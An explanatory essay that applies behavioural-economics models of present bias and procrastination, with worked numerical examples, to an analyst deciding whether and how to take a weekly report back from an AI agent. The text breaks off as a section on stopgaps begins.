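# More options for taking work back from AI, and the procrastination they can cause

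## Taking work back from AI as a task that can be put off

An AI agent is a software system that carries out tasks on someone's behalf with little direct supervision. People now give agents recurring jobs as well as one-off errands, and some later want to take a job back. Taking work back means that a person or an organisation resumes a task, or the decisions in it, that AI had been doing. It usually takes effort on the day and brings benefits later. The same is true of diets and pension paperwork, which people are notorious for putting off. Economists have a fairly precise theory of why, and it implies that adding another way to take work back, even a better one, can lead a person who would have acted to do nothing.

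Suppose an analyst at a charity used to write a report on donations every Monday, and last spring she gave the job to an agent. Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork*, a help page for the company's agent product, lists weekly reports among the common uses. The user describes the job once, and the agent then compiles the data and writes the summary on schedule, even while the user's computer is asleep. The agent's reports are fine, but the analyst means to take the job back because she liked writing the report and has noticed that she can no longer answer questions about the figures without looking them up.

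Many people share her second motive. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people want from AI agents in daily life and at work, found that their choices about delegation reflected how much they valued taking part in an activity, as well as trust and financial benefit. She has also handed over more than the typing, since for months the agent has been deciding which numbers lead the report and which to leave out. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents work from vague instructions, so users who delegate a task also delegate considerable authority over how it gets done.

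She could take the work back in several ways. She could pause the agent and write next Monday's report herself, take back the commentary and leave the tables to the agent, or spend two days relearning the donations database and then resume the whole job. She could also leave things alone and decide after the busy season. A *way back* is a particular means of taking work back, with its own immediate effort and later benefits. Pausing the agent is easy, because Anthropic lets users edit, pause, resume or delete a scheduled task from a single page, but she then has to spend Monday morning writing the report.

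### Momentary takeover and lasting return

Most of the features that agents offer for regaining control serve a different purpose. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines 22 agent systems and describes two mechanisms for transferring control. Interruption lets the user pause or stop the agent at any point, and takeover lets her operate the task environment directly or carry out some of the steps herself. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) promised users both, and said that the agent would resume where it left off after an interruption.

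A momentary takeover means stopping, steering or replacing the AI for part of one task, after which it may carry on. A lasting return changes who does the work from then on. For example, OpenAI offered to have its agent produce a metrics report every Monday morning. A user could take over the browser every Monday, and the report would still be assigned to the agent.

The two differ in when the effort and the benefit come. When the analyst stops the agent from mailing a draft to the wrong list, both come within the same minute, so a tendency to favour the present gives her no reason to delay. It may even make her act too soon, because people who favour the present tend to do things with immediate rewards too early, which O'Donoghue and Rabin call "preproperation" in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999). An impatient user might well take over from an agent that was doing the work well.

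A lasting return takes two days of relearning now, while the benefits (knowing the figures, catching errors, enjoying the work) arrive gradually over months. Some takeovers look similar, as when a user stops the agent today to correct a fault that wouldn't have hurt her until next quarter. But only the lasting return clearly requires effort now for benefits later, which makes it easy to put off.

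Designers have reasons to offer users more ways to take work back from AI. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures drawn from incidents, concludes that agent interfaces let users hand over authority but give them almost no way to limit it. Users who regained control mostly did so from outside the interface, through a second device, an administrator or, in one case, the police. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* recommends adjustable boundaries, so that users can keep selected parts of an activity for themselves. This seems sensible, but it leaves open whether more options help somebody who is inclined to put the choice off.

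One charity's Monday report hardly matters by itself, but many such decisions could matter together. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over economies, culture and states through a great many small decisions to let AI do what humans used to do, without any AI seizing power. It argues that these systems have served people tolerably well partly because they could not run without people. As firms and governments need human labour and judgement less, strikes, votes and spending become less effective, and losing influence in one area makes it harder to keep in the others. The paper adds that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent this. An agent that writes exactly the report its user wanted has still removed a person from the work. The paper attributes the loss of influence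 mainly to competition, not procrastination, and its argument is a chain of plausible steps rather than a measurement. But if people who want work back keep failing to take it, the shift to AI will go further than they would choose, even where no competitor is pressuring them.

### Present bias

In textbook economics, a person discounts the future at a constant rate, so her ranking of two future dates doesn't change just because time passes, but real people's rankings do change. O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine a choice, made in February, between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. They expect that virtually everyone would choose the seven hours, but that when 1 April came, most of us would put the work off and accept the extra hour. They support this familiar pattern by appealing to experience, not data.

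They call the tendency *present bias*, and the usual way to write it down needs only two parameters:

Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …)

Here u is how good or bad a period is for the person, with effort counting as negative, and Uₜ is the total she uses to rank her options at time t. The discount factor δ represents ordinary impatience, which discounts a delay of a given length by the same proportion whenever she evaluates it. The present-bias parameter β reduces the weight of every future period by the same proportion, whether it is a week or a decade away. The formula reduces to standard exponential discounting when β is 1, but a β below 1 gives extra weight to whichever period is currently the present.

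*Now or Later?* (Crawford, 2014) illustrates this with an example. Exercise takes an immediate effort of 6 and brings a benefit of 8 later, for someone with β = ½ and δ = 1. Exercising today is worth −6 + ½ × 8 = −2 to her, so she doesn't. Exercising tomorrow is worth ½ × (−6 + 8) = 1, so she plans to do that. When tomorrow comes, exercising is worth −2 again, so she puts it off once more.

Robert Strotz studied time-inconsistent preferences in general in 1956, and Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak wrote down the β–δ formula in 1968 to describe how one generation cares about the next. George Akerlof showed in 1991 how someone who wrongly expects to act tomorrow can put off a task over and over, though he attributed this to the vividness of today's burdens rather than to discounting. O'Donoghue and Rabin write in *Present Bias* (2015) that the idea took hold in economics with David Laibson's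 1994 dissertation, which applied the formula to self-control within a single person. They also stress that β applies to effort and enjoyment when a person experiences them, not to when money changes hands. For the analyst taking work back, it applies to the tedium of relearning the database, regardless of when anyone gets paid for it.

A present-biased person's behavior depends on how she expects to behave later. A *naive* person doesn't expect to be present-biased in future, so she believes that next week she will act as she now wants her later self to act. A *sophisticated* person knows exactly how biased she will be. A *partially naive* person knows she will be biased but underestimates by how much. In *Choice and Procrastination*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000) represent these beliefs with β̂, the value of β that a person believes she will have from the next period on. If her true β is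 0.7, then β̂ is 0.7 if she is sophisticated, 1 if she is fully naive, and between the two if she is partially naive.

Their 1999 article gives an example about writing a report. The report must be written on one of the next four Saturdays, and writing it means missing that day's film. The films get better each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13. A person without present bias writes the report on the first Saturday and misses the worst film. If β is ½, the naive person compares missing a film worth 3 today with missing one worth 5 next week, which feels like 2.5, and goes to the cinema. She goes again on the second Saturday, when she compares 5 with half of 8, and on the third, when she compares 8 with half of 13. So she writes the report on the last Saturday and misses the best film. The sophisticated person has the same tastes, but she can see that she would put the report off on the third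 Saturday. On the second Saturday she therefore compares 5 with half of 13, and writes the report. She still goes to the cinema on the first Saturday, because she knows she will delay by only one week.

The evidence on how many people are naive is mixed. Some people pay to restrict their own later choices, which makes sense only if they foresee trouble. But Crawford cites a 2006 study by Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier of health clubs whose members paid about $75 a month and went about four times. Each visit cost them roughly $19, when they could have paid $10 at the door. They seem to have badly overestimated how often they would go, though some might have bought a flat rate to push themselves to go. O'Donoghue and Rabin think that some degree of naivety generally explains behaviour better than none, but they admit that it is hard to find clean data on how naive people are.

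### One way back, and whether she takes it

Now the analyst has only one way to take the work back, and no deadline. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's model, a person chooses each period whether to do a task, and she cannot commit herself to doing it later. Doing it takes effort c in that period and yields a benefit v in every later period. Writing a report also takes effort every week, so v here is the benefit left after that effort. The model treats the task as final, which here means that she never hands the work back to the AI.

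If the analyst is fully naive, she believes that should she skip this week she will certainly do it next week, because she imagines her future self as free of present bias, and a person free of present bias would get on with it. So she is only ever comparing now with next week. Waiting moves the cost out of the present, where it feels like βδc instead of c, and that saves her (1 − βδ)c. Waiting also forfeits one week of benefit, which she values today at βδv. She acts now only if the forfeited benefit is at least as large as the saving, or in other words if

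v/c ≥ (1 − βδ)/(βδ).

With weekly periods, β = 0.7 and δ = 0.99, βδ is 0.693 and the threshold is 0.307/0.693, or about 0.44. These values are illustrative, although a β of 0.7 is close to the two-thirds that Crawford gives as an example of a plausible figure. A weekly δ of 0.99 implies more impatience than it might appear to, since it compounds to about 0.59 over a year. But the threshold here depends almost entirely on β, and raising δ to 0.999 only lowers it to 0.43.

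Suppose the way back is a *limited return*, in which she resumes the commentary and leaves the tables to the agent. This takes 2 units of effort and yields 1 unit of benefit a week, a benefit-to-effort ratio of 0.5. Waiting a week would save her 0.61 and lose her 0.69, so she does it at once, even though she is naive.

Suppose the same return costs 3, perhaps because someone has reorganised the files. The ratio drops to 0.33. Waiting a week saves 0.92 and still forfeits only 0.69, so she waits, sincerely intending to do it next Monday. The numbers are the same next Monday, so she puts it off again with the same intention, and she keeps doing this every week.

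She has never decided against the return. Even with her present bias, doing it now is worth −3 + 0.7 × 99 = 66.3 to her, and never doing it is worth nothing. O'Donoghue and Rabin call a task worthwhile when a person would rather do it now than never. With a benefit of 1 a week, the analyst would regard any return costing up to about 69 as worthwhile, but she will carry out only those that cost less than about 2.3. The long-run benefit makes her want the return, but it barely affects whether she begins this Monday, because a week's delay loses her only one week's benefit.

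O'Donoghue and Rabin acknowledge that endless delay is an artefact of the simple model. In practice, a deadline may end the delay, or the person may notice that she never follows through on her plans and finally do the task. They suspect that people learn this slowly and don't apply the lesson well to other situations.

The predicted delay depends on the length of a period. If the analyst made the choice every day instead of every week, with the same β, a day's delay would lose her only a seventh of a week's benefit, and she would put off even the return that costs 2. A week is a defensible unit in her case because the report is due weekly and a return has to start on a Monday. For work that an agent does continuously, the right unit is much less obvious, and the same arithmetic would predict more delay with a shorter one.

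A sophisticated analyst is just as tempted to wait when the day comes, but she knows she will be tempted again next Monday. For the return that costs 3, she values acting now at 66.3, waiting one week at 66.5 and waiting two weeks at 65.9, so she would accept a delay of one week but not two. She may therefore skip one Monday, but she won't skip the next as well, because she knows she would be tempted again the Monday after and would end up waiting two weeks. Nor will she delay forever. Acting now is worth far more to her than never acting, so if she foresaw that she would never act, she would act immediately.

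This protection also applies to jobs with many steps. In *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016) proved that, with no ordinary discounting, a sophisticated person's total cost stays within a fixed multiple of the lowest possible cost. The multiple is the weight she puts on the present relative to the future, 1/β, which is about 1.4 when β is 0.7. A naive person's cost can grow exponentially with the size of the job.

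Even a partly naive person can get stuck. Suppose the analyst's true β is 0.7 and she believes that from next week it will be 0.75. Facing the return that costs 3, she still expects to delay somewhat, and she gets the job done by the second Monday. If she believes 0.76 instead, she is certain that she will act next Monday, so she waits this Monday and every Monday after it. O'Donoghue and Rabin proved more generally that however small the gap between what a person believes about her future present bias and the truth, there is some worthwhile task that she will put off indefinitely.

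## How a better option can lead a person to do nothing

When the limited return (effort 2, benefit 1 a week) was her only way to take work back, the naive analyst took back part of her report on the first Monday. Suppose she can also choose a *full return* (effort 10, benefit 2 a week), in which she relearns the donations database and resumes the whole report. She considers the full return much better, and over any long period she is right. But when both options are available, she never takes either.

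O'Donoghue and Rabin published this result in 2001, in the final version of *Choice and Procrastination*. In earlier models, the procrastinator had a single task and only had to decide when to do it. In theirs, she also has to decide which task to do, and she can end up doing nothing because she makes the two decisions in different ways. They opened the paper with Voltaire's line that the better is the enemy of the good, though they admit he meant something more like "if it ain't broke, don't fix it".

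### The menu model

As with a single task, completing a task takes effort c now and brings a benefit v in every later period, and the person cannot commit herself in advance. But now she faces the same menu of several tasks every period. She can complete only one of them, once, so if the analyst does the limited return, she gives up the full return for good. O'Donoghue and Rabin relax this strong assumption only in some closing remarks about quick fixes. The lack of commitment also matters, because if the analyst could bind herself this Monday to start the full return next Monday, she would, and it would get done.

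A benefit of v in every later period adds up to δv/(1 − δ), so doing a task now is worth

βδv/(1 − δ) − c

to her. Doing it d periods from now is worth

βδᵈ [δv/(1 − δ) − c].

If she acts now, β shrinks the benefit but leaves the effort at full size. If she waits, it shrinks both.

Her choice today depends on what she expects to do later, so the model also includes a rule for her expectations. She expects her future self to do whatever is best for someone with a present bias of β̂ who looks ahead in the same way. O'Donoghue and Rabin also require her expectations to be consistent over time, so she must expect the same thing about a date in May next week as she does this week.

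*Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (Sarver, 2024) shows that without that requirement, even a fully sophisticated person, who is right about her own β, could delay forever. Suppose she would accept a delay of one week but not two. If she could revise her forecast freely, she could expect every Monday to act the following Monday, and never act. The requirement rules this out, so any endless delay in the model comes from misjudging future present bias and not from some other mistake about the future.

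### Choosing the task and choosing the day

The analyst ranks the two returns by what each is worth to her if she does it now. With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.99, each unit of weekly benefit is worth 69.3, because it continues for years. The limited return is therefore worth 69.3 − 2 = 67.3 and the full return 138.6 − 10 = 128.6, so she ranks the full return well above the limited one.

As before, whether she starts the full return this Monday depends on what she would save and what she would forfeit by waiting a week. She would save 3.07 and forfeit 1.39. The extra unit of weekly benefit raised the full return's score in her ranking by 69.3, but added only 0.69 to what she would forfeit by waiting.

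| | Worth to her if she does it this Monday | Worth to her if she does it next Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Limited return (effort 2, benefit 1 a week) | 67.3 | 67.2 |
| Full return (effort 10, benefit 2 a week) | 128.6 | 130.3 |

She picks the option with the largest number in the table, so she leaves the report with the agent this week and plans to relearn the database next Monday. Next Monday the table is the same, so she puts it off again. She never seriously considers the limited return, because it is worth about half of what she believes she is about to get. By the end of a year, the limited return would have given her 51 units of benefit for 2 units of effort.

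O'Donoghue and Rabin prove more generally that a task's long-run value does not protect it from delay. They start with a menu of tasks from which a person with some naivety would do one, then change the efforts and benefits while keeping each task's net value to her the same. She still plans to do the same task, but if it now takes enough effort relative to its benefit per period, she no longer does it. A small change can be enough when the limited return is the only option. If its effort rises from 2 to 3 and its weekly benefit from 1 to about 1.014, it is still worth 67.3 to the analyst, but she puts it off forever.

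The present bias doesn't have to be strong either. Bushong's lecture slides *Behavioral Economics* (2025) give an example with daily choices, β = 0.9 and δ = 0.999. A quick fix to a computer takes one minute and saves nine and a half minutes on every later day. If this is the only option, a naive person does it at once, because it is worth 8,540 minutes to her if she does it today and 8,532 if she waits until tomorrow. Then she discovers a full fix that takes two hours and saves ten minutes a day. This one is worth 8,871 minutes if she does it today and 8,874 if she waits until tomorrow. So every day she plans to do the full fix the next day, and she never does either one. Waiting looks better by only about three minutes, but she loses the nine and a half minutes a day that the quick fix would have saved.

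### How much naivety it takes

So far the analyst has been fully naive. O'Donoghue and Rabin use a person's *tolerance for delay*, the longest wait she would accept rather than act now, to work out how naive she must be for the result to hold. For the full return, acting now is worth 128.6 to the analyst, while waiting one week is worth 130.3, two weeks 129.0 and three weeks 127.7, so her tolerance is two weeks.

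A fully sophisticated analyst knows that she will be just as tolerant of delay in future. She won't accept a three-week delay, so she puts the job off only briefly, as with the single return that cost 3, and completes it by the third Monday at the latest.

Now suppose she believes that her β will be 0.75 from next week on. Somebody with that bias would tolerate a delay of one week but not two. So she is confident that if she skips today, she will still do the full return within two weeks. She tolerates a two-week delay, so she skips today, and she skips every later Monday for the same reason. In general, a person procrastinates when she expects to tolerate at least one period less delay in the future than she tolerates now.

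There is also a simpler test that doesn't involve counting weeks. When the same task tops both her present plans and her expected future ones, she is sure to procrastinate on it if

v/c < (1 − βδ/β̂)/(βδ).

The full return has a benefit-to-effort ratio of 0.2, so the inequality holds for any β̂ above about 0.80. This simple test is a little too cautious, because counting the weeks gives a threshold of about 0.73. If two analysts both have a true β of 0.7, the one who believes hers is 0.72 takes back her whole report within three weeks, while the one who believes hers is 0.74 takes back none of it.

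Almost complete self-knowledge protects her here, yet O'Donoghue and Rabin also proved that any naivety at all can cause endless delay. Sarver explains how the two results fit together. With any given menu, she behaves exactly as a sophisticated person would once her naivety is small enough. But how small it must be depends on the menu, so however slight her naivety, some menu will make her delay endlessly. Mathematicians would say that as her naivety shrinks, her behaviour converges to a sophisticated person's pointwise but not uniformly.

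More self-knowledge doesn't always lead to earlier action, either. Sarver returns to the example of the report and the four films, in which a sophisticated person with a β of ½ writes the report on the second Saturday. Someone with the same β who believes it will be 0.62 writes it on the first Saturday, the best date, because she thinks she would otherwise delay until the third. If she believes it will be 0.63, she leaves the report until the last Saturday.

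How abruptly naivety changes behavior depends partly on how one models it. O'Donoghue and Rabin consider only plans with a definite yes or no for each period. Asheim (2008), in *Procrastination, partial naivete, and behavioral welfare analysis*, points out that if their framework lets the person expect to act with some probability each period, the slightest naivety can cause someone who would have acted fairly soon to never act. He considers this jump a good reason to define partial naivety differently. In his definition, a partially naive person thinks there is some chance that next week she will still want what she wants now, and will therefore carry out today's plan.

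For the full return, Asheim's formula gives a probability of about 0.43 that a fully aware analyst acts on any given Monday. If she is slightly naive and believes there is a 20% chance that she will still follow today's plan next week, the probability falls to about 0.29, so in this version a little naivety only delays her. If she puts that chance at 43% or more, she still never acts.

### Which added options do the harm

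The analyst's case is an instance of O'Donoghue and Rabin's Proposition 5, which has one part for fully sophisticated people and another for everyone else. If a fully sophisticated person would act when facing some menu of options, adding options to it cannot make her procrastinate. This is because, as with a single task, she never delays forever while something worthwhile is available, and adding options doesn't remove the worthwhile task. A sophisticated analyst with both returns available may delay for a week or two, but then she takes back the whole report.

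Chen, in *Essays on Behavioral Economics and Sophisticated Procrastination*, proposes that people who know they tend to delay may still struggle to act on that knowledge. In one of Chen's experiments, many participants avoided the latest possible deadline but hesitated to commit to any particular date. Chen's account casts doubt on the step in O'Donoghue and Rabin's proof where foreseeing endless delay is enough to make a person act that same day.

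For anyone with some naivety, the proposition goes the other way. Take any menu from which she would act, and there is some task that will make her procrastinate if somebody adds it. The proof shows how to build one. Let the task she currently plans have effort c* and benefit v*, and let the new task have a larger effort c′ and a larger benefit v′. To displace the old task from her plans, the new one must offer enough extra benefit for its extra effort:

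(v′ − v*)/(c′ − c*) > (1 − δ)/(βδ).

For her to put it off, its whole benefit must be small relative to its whole effort:

v′/c′ < (1 − βδ/β̂)/(βδ).

Whenever β̂ is larger than β, the upper inequality has a smaller bound than the lower one. We can then choose a benefit-to-effort ratio between the two bounds and make the task large enough that what she already had hardly matters.

For a fully naive analyst, the bounds are 0.014 and 0.443. The full return offers 1 extra unit of benefit a week for 8 extra units of effort, a ratio of 0.125. That is above the lower bound, so she plans on the full return. Its overall ratio is 0.2, which is below the upper bound, so she puts it off. The range is wide enough that many realistic ways to take back a job would fall within it.

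An analyst who believes her β will be 0.71 is much harder to stop. Her bounds are 0.014 and 0.035, and she would do the full return. One option that would stop her takes 100 units of effort and yields 3 a week. She would tolerate a 24-week delay on it but thinks she would tolerate only 23 weeks in future, so she always expects to have done it within 24 weeks. But this option takes fifty times the effort of the limited return, which seems closer to retraining as an accountant than to taking back a weekly report. Proposition 5 establishes that a harmful option exists for every degree of naivety, but how often people meet one depends heavily on how naive they are.

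Many added options do no harm. If the analyst could take the whole report back for 4 units of effort, because a colleague had written good notes on the database, she would do so on the first Monday. With a benefit of 2 a week, the full return is harmless at any effort up to about 4.5. An option that took 10 units of effort and yielded only 1 a week would also be harmless, because it is plainly worse than the limited return and she would never plan to take it. An added option does harm when it is good enough that she plans to take it, but takes so much effort relative to its weekly benefit that she doesn't carry it out.

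The fully naive analyst judges whether an option is good enough by the preferences she expects to have later. Suppose the alternative to the limited return is a very thorough one that costs 80 and yields 2 a week. If she had to act today, she would choose the limited return, which is worth 67.3 to her, over the thorough one, which is worth 58.6. But she expects to be free of present bias next week, and she would then prefer the thorough return, by 118 to 97. Today, she values doing the thorough return next Monday at 81.8, which is more than 67.3, so she waits for an option that she wouldn't choose on any Monday when she had to start.

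### An option nobody uses

Ordinary choice theory rules this behaviour out. If a person chooses the limited return over doing nothing, the theory allows her to switch to the full return when it becomes available, or to keep the limited return, but not to switch to doing nothing. Adding the full return doesn't make the limited return worse or doing nothing better, so if she isn't going to use it, it shouldn't change her choice between the other two.

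The analyst's actions break this rule, but her plans follow it. Each Monday she compares the returns and the dates and ranks "full return, next Monday" first, which is a consistent ranking. She never decides that doing nothing is better than the limited return. Her mistake is to treat next Monday's full return as something she can choose now, when she can only predict whether she will do it, and she predicts wrongly.

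Other people will find it hard to tell what the analyst wants from what she leaves undone. A manager who sees the agent still writing the report a year later might reasonably conclude that she likes it that way. O'Donoghue and Rabin warn against this inference, and jokingly call their warning the "Strong Axiom of Revealed Procrastination". If somebody never does the only task she is considering, they write, we learn little about whether she wants to do it, and we learn even less if she has a menu of tasks.

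### When more is at stake

In the model, higher stakes can make procrastination worse when a person has a menu of tasks to choose from. With a single task, a larger benefit or more patience makes a naive person more likely to act, though for a partially naive person there can be a middle range where the effect flips back and forth.

O'Donoghue and Rabin show this with a fully naive person whose β is 0.6. She can do a small task that takes no effort and yields 11 a period, or a large one that takes 40 units of effort and yields 20 a period. They then raise the stakes, either by making her more patient or by doubling the benefits of both tasks.

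| | Small task now | Large task now | Her best plan for next period | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.8, benefits 11 and 20 | 26.4 | 8.0 | 21.1 | Small task, at once |
| δ = 0.9, benefits 11 and 20 | 59.4 | 68.0 | 75.6 | Nothing |
| δ = 0.8, benefits 22 and 40 | 52.8 | 56.0 | 57.6 | Nothing |
| δ = 0.8, benefits 44 and 80 | 105.6 | 152.0 | 134.4 | Large task, at once |

When the benefits are lowest, she chooses the small task. When they rise, the large task becomes worth doing, so she plans to do that instead but keeps putting off the effort of 40. Meanwhile, she doesn't do the small task either, even though it requires no effort. When the benefits double again, she would lose so much by delaying the large task one period that she does it immediately.

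So when the stakes are higher, she loses more by each delay, which pushes her to act, but she also makes more ambitious plans, which are easier to put off. Which effect is stronger depends on the menu of tasks. If one task has the highest benefit available, there is a limit to how ambitious she can get. Once the stakes are high enough for her to plan that task, raising every benefit further can only help her act. The analyst has reached this point, since she already plans the full return. If the benefits of both returns doubled, she would still fall just short of acting, but if they tripled, she would do the full return this Monday.

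More patience wouldn't help her in the same way. She acts only if the benefit-to-effort ratio is at least about 0.44, and raising δ barely lowers that threshold. The full return's ratio is only 0.2, so caring more about the distant future would make her value the full return more without getting her to start it.

Patience is most harmful when a person can always do the job a bit more thoroughly. O'Donoghue and Rabin consider menus in which more effort always brings more benefit, but the benefit from each extra unit of effort eventually shrinks toward zero. Given such a menu, anyone who is even slightly naive will procrastinate if she is patient enough.

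Suppose the analyst can put as much effort as she likes into relearning the database, and the weekly benefit equals the square root of that effort. Let K = δ/(1 − δ). The best she can do today is worth β²K²/4 to her. If she is fully naive, what she expects to do next week is worth βδK²/4 to her today, so she waits whenever δ is larger than β. With a β of 0.7, she waits if her weekly discount factor is above 0.7, which in practice is true of everyone.

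O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that adding the same fixed benefit to every task ends procrastination for any menu, if the addition is large enough. The ambitious plan becomes no more attractive relative to the modest one, but each delay forgoes more benefit. The analyst would do the full return once both returns gained about 2.4 extra units a week.

### How much she loses

When a person ranks the same outcomes differently on different days, it isn't obvious how to judge whether she has harmed herself. O'Donoghue and Rabin mostly use *long-run utility*, which sets β to 1 and so values her life as she would have before any of it was immediate. By this measure, the limited return is worth 97 to the analyst, the full return 188 and doing nothing 0. She ended up with 97 when the limited return was her only option, but with 0 once the full return was added, because she then did nothing.

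To compare losses across cases, they divide the shortfall from the best possible outcome by the effort of the best task. The analyst's loss is 188/10, or 18.8. Giving in to present bias once can cause a loss of at most (1 − β)/β on this scale, which is 0.43 for her. She loses far more because she gives in every week. They also prove that a naive person's loss has no upper limit.

The verdict on the analyst doesn't depend on judging her by a β that isn't hers, an approach that some economists dislike and Asheim calls paternalistic. If asked on any Monday, with her present bias in full force, she will prefer having done the full return on the first Monday to never doing it. Asheim's test compares a person's strategies by her actual preferences at every point where she still has a decision to make, and by that test, partial naivety is also a loss in his model of a single task. In their 2015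 review, O'Donoghue and Rabin acknowledge that economists haven't agreed on a single standard, but observe that the main candidates often lead to the same conclusions.

### Deadlines and learning

An outside deadline would eventually get the analyst to act. If the charity were going to make the agent's job permanent after the last Monday in June, then on that Monday waiting would be worth nothing to her and the full return would be worth 128.6, so she would do it, months late. Having other work might also help. O'Donoghue and Rabin conjecture that a busy person procrastinates less, because skipping today's job delays everything queued behind it.

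The harder objection is that after twenty Mondays she ought to have noticed that she keeps procrastinating. The model leaves out this kind of learning. In *Procrastination and Learning about Self-Control* (Christensen and Murooka, 2019), the person can choose to learn the truth about her future self-control, but doing so takes up a period in which she can do nothing else, and she may put that off too.

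In one of their examples, before a person can do a task, she has to learn how much self-control she will have. Learning is free, while the task costs 1 and brings slightly more than 1.5 a period later. If she is more than about 86% sure that she will be consistent in future, she puts off learning until the last moment that still allows her to finish. They also describe a choice much like the analyst's, in which someone who would do well to start an apprenticeship now keeps planning to go to university next year and ends up doing neither.

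When learning about oneself takes no effort, Christensen and Murooka's result requires a form of discounting in which people change how they weigh two dates against each other even while both are still in the future, a property the β–δ formula doesn't have. Christensen and Murooka also contrast their finding with a 2011 result by Ali, in which people who revise their beliefs automatically and can take up a flexible commitment do learn the truth about themselves. So an analyst might escape after a few wasted months if she reflects on her record without having to set time aside for it, but she might not if reflection is another task she can put off until next Monday.

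## Later dates, partial returns and stopgaps

The full return stopped the analyst from acting because it looked better than the limited return, took much more effort, and ruled out the limited return. There are many other ways to add options, and present bias affects each differently.

| Added option | Example | Naive person | Sophisticated person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better way back that takes much more effort | Relearning the whole database | May stop acting altogether | Still acts, perhaps a little later |
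| An easier way to do what she already plans | A colleague's notes on the database | No harm, and may get her to act | No harm |
| An inferior way back | As much effort for less benefit | No effect | No effect |
| An extra date | One more training day | May act later than the added date | May act earlier than before |
| A stopgap | Pausing the agent | Likelier to do something, less likely to finish | Still finishes, perhaps a little later |
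| A series of steps | Relearning one part at a time | Finishes if no step is too big, but may start and never finish | Finishes, or never starts |

### Easier and inferior ways back

An easier way to do exactly what the analyst already plans can only help her. But if she had sensibly been ignoring one way of taking work back from the AI, making that way easier can hurt her.

Suppose relearning the whole database took 120 units of effort and brought a benefit of 2 a week. The naive analyst would dismiss the idea and do the limited return (effort 2, benefit 1 a week) on the first Monday. If new software cut the 120 units to 10, she would plan to relearn the whole database instead and end up doing neither. With the other numbers unchanged, she does neither whenever relearning the database takes between about 4.5 and 101 units.

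Adding an inferior way to take work back from AI still has no effect, and adding a modest option doesn't help someone who already keeps putting off an ambitious one. If an analyst has put off a full return for a year, offering her a limited return won't end her procrastination as long as she still has to choose between the two.

### An extra date

In the menu model the analyst can act on any Monday, so there are no dates left to add. In practice, only a few dates may be available. A firm might be able to drop an agent only when its contract comes up for renewal, or a trainer might visit only on certain days. Freeman (2021), in *Revealing Naïveté and Sophistication from Procrastination and Preproperation*, studied what happens when someone who must do a task exactly once gets one more date to do it.

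Suppose the charity has told the analyst to take the report back by day 3. The charity's database keeps changing, so relearning it takes 16 units of effort on day 1, 20 on day 2 and 25 on day 3. The benefits come much later and are the same whichever day she picks. Her β is 0.7, and δ is 1 to keep the sums simple.

If she can act only on day 1 or day 3, she compares 16 now with 0.7 × 25 = 17.5 and acts on day 1. If she can also act on day 2, a naive analyst compares 16 with 0.7 × 20 = 14, so she waits and plans to act on day 2. On day 2, she compares 20 with 17.5 and waits again. On day 3 she must act, which takes 25 units of effort. Having day 2 available increased her effort by 9 units, even though she never used it.

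A sophisticated analyst can see that she would skip day 2. For her, skipping day 1 means working on day 3, which feels like 17.5, so she still acts on day 1.

O'Donoghue and Rabin had warned that we learn little about what a person wants from her choice from a single menu. Freeman responds that we can learn a good deal about her self-knowledge by comparing her choices from two menus. If she acts on day 1 when offered days 1 and 3, but waits until day 3 when day 2 is also offered, she must be at least partly naive.

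The proof in Freeman's working paper *Revealing Sophistication and Naïveté from Procrastination* (2016) doesn't depend on the β–δ formula. A naive person expects to use an extra date well, so adding one can only make waiting look more attractive to her. A sophisticated person considers whether she would actually use it. If she wouldn't, it gives her no reason to change what she does earlier. If she would, she will finish by then at the latest. The new date can't cause her to finish after it in either case.

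Sophistication shows up in the opposite way, when someone acts earlier because of a later date she doesn't use. Nobody who was fully naive would do that. If the analyst can choose only day 1 or day 2, she acts on day 2 whether she is naive or sophisticated, because 14 is less than 16. If she can also choose day 3, the naive analyst waits until then. The sophisticated one acts on day 1 instead, because she knows that she would no longer do the work on day 2.

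Freeman gives the example of a professor who moves a deadline from the start of the exam period to the end. A naive student starts the assignment later, expecting to use the extra time well. A more sophisticated student may foresee that she would now put it off until just before an important exam, and so finish it sooner than under the old deadline.

Partly naive people can show either pattern, depending on the dates they are offered. With efforts of 16, 20 and 25, the threshold is β̂ = 0.8, because someone with a β of 0.8 would be indifferent on day 2 between 20 now and 25 tomorrow. An analyst who believes her β will be below 0.8 acts on day 1, and one who believes it will be higher ends up working on day 3. Raising the effort on day 2 to 22 raises the threshold to 0.88. An experimenter who already knows a person's tastes and true β can use a few such menus to narrow down what she believes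 about herself. Freeman and Laughren have since used the idea in a laboratory experiment.

According to the 2021 abstract, an unused date can delay a naive person but not a sophisticated one. That is a little too broad, because it holds for three dates but can fail for four. One counterexample is O'Donoghue and Rabin's student with a β of ½, who has to miss a film worth 3, 5, 8 or 13 to write her report. If she is sophisticated and has only the first three Saturdays, she writes the report on the first, because she knows that on the second she would put it off to the third. If she also has the fourth Saturday, she writes it on the second, as in the original example. The fourth Saturday therefore delays her by a week although she never uses it, but she still finishes before it, as Freeman's theorem requires. A delay shows that a person is naive only if she finishes after an added date that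 she didn't use.

An extra date does less damage in Freeman's setting than an extra task does in the menu model, because the person eventually has to do the work, even if she does it late and with more effort. The remedy is also simple in principle, since removing day 2 would bring the naive analyst back to day 1. Computer scientists study such deliberate deletions, for example in *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (2026).

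### Stopgaps

In the menu model, whichever task a person does is final, but in practice they can often do another one later. Someone with a leaking roof can cover it with a tarpaulin today and mend it next month. The tarpaulin is a stopgap, an easy partial measure that gives some of the benefit while the full job remains to be done.

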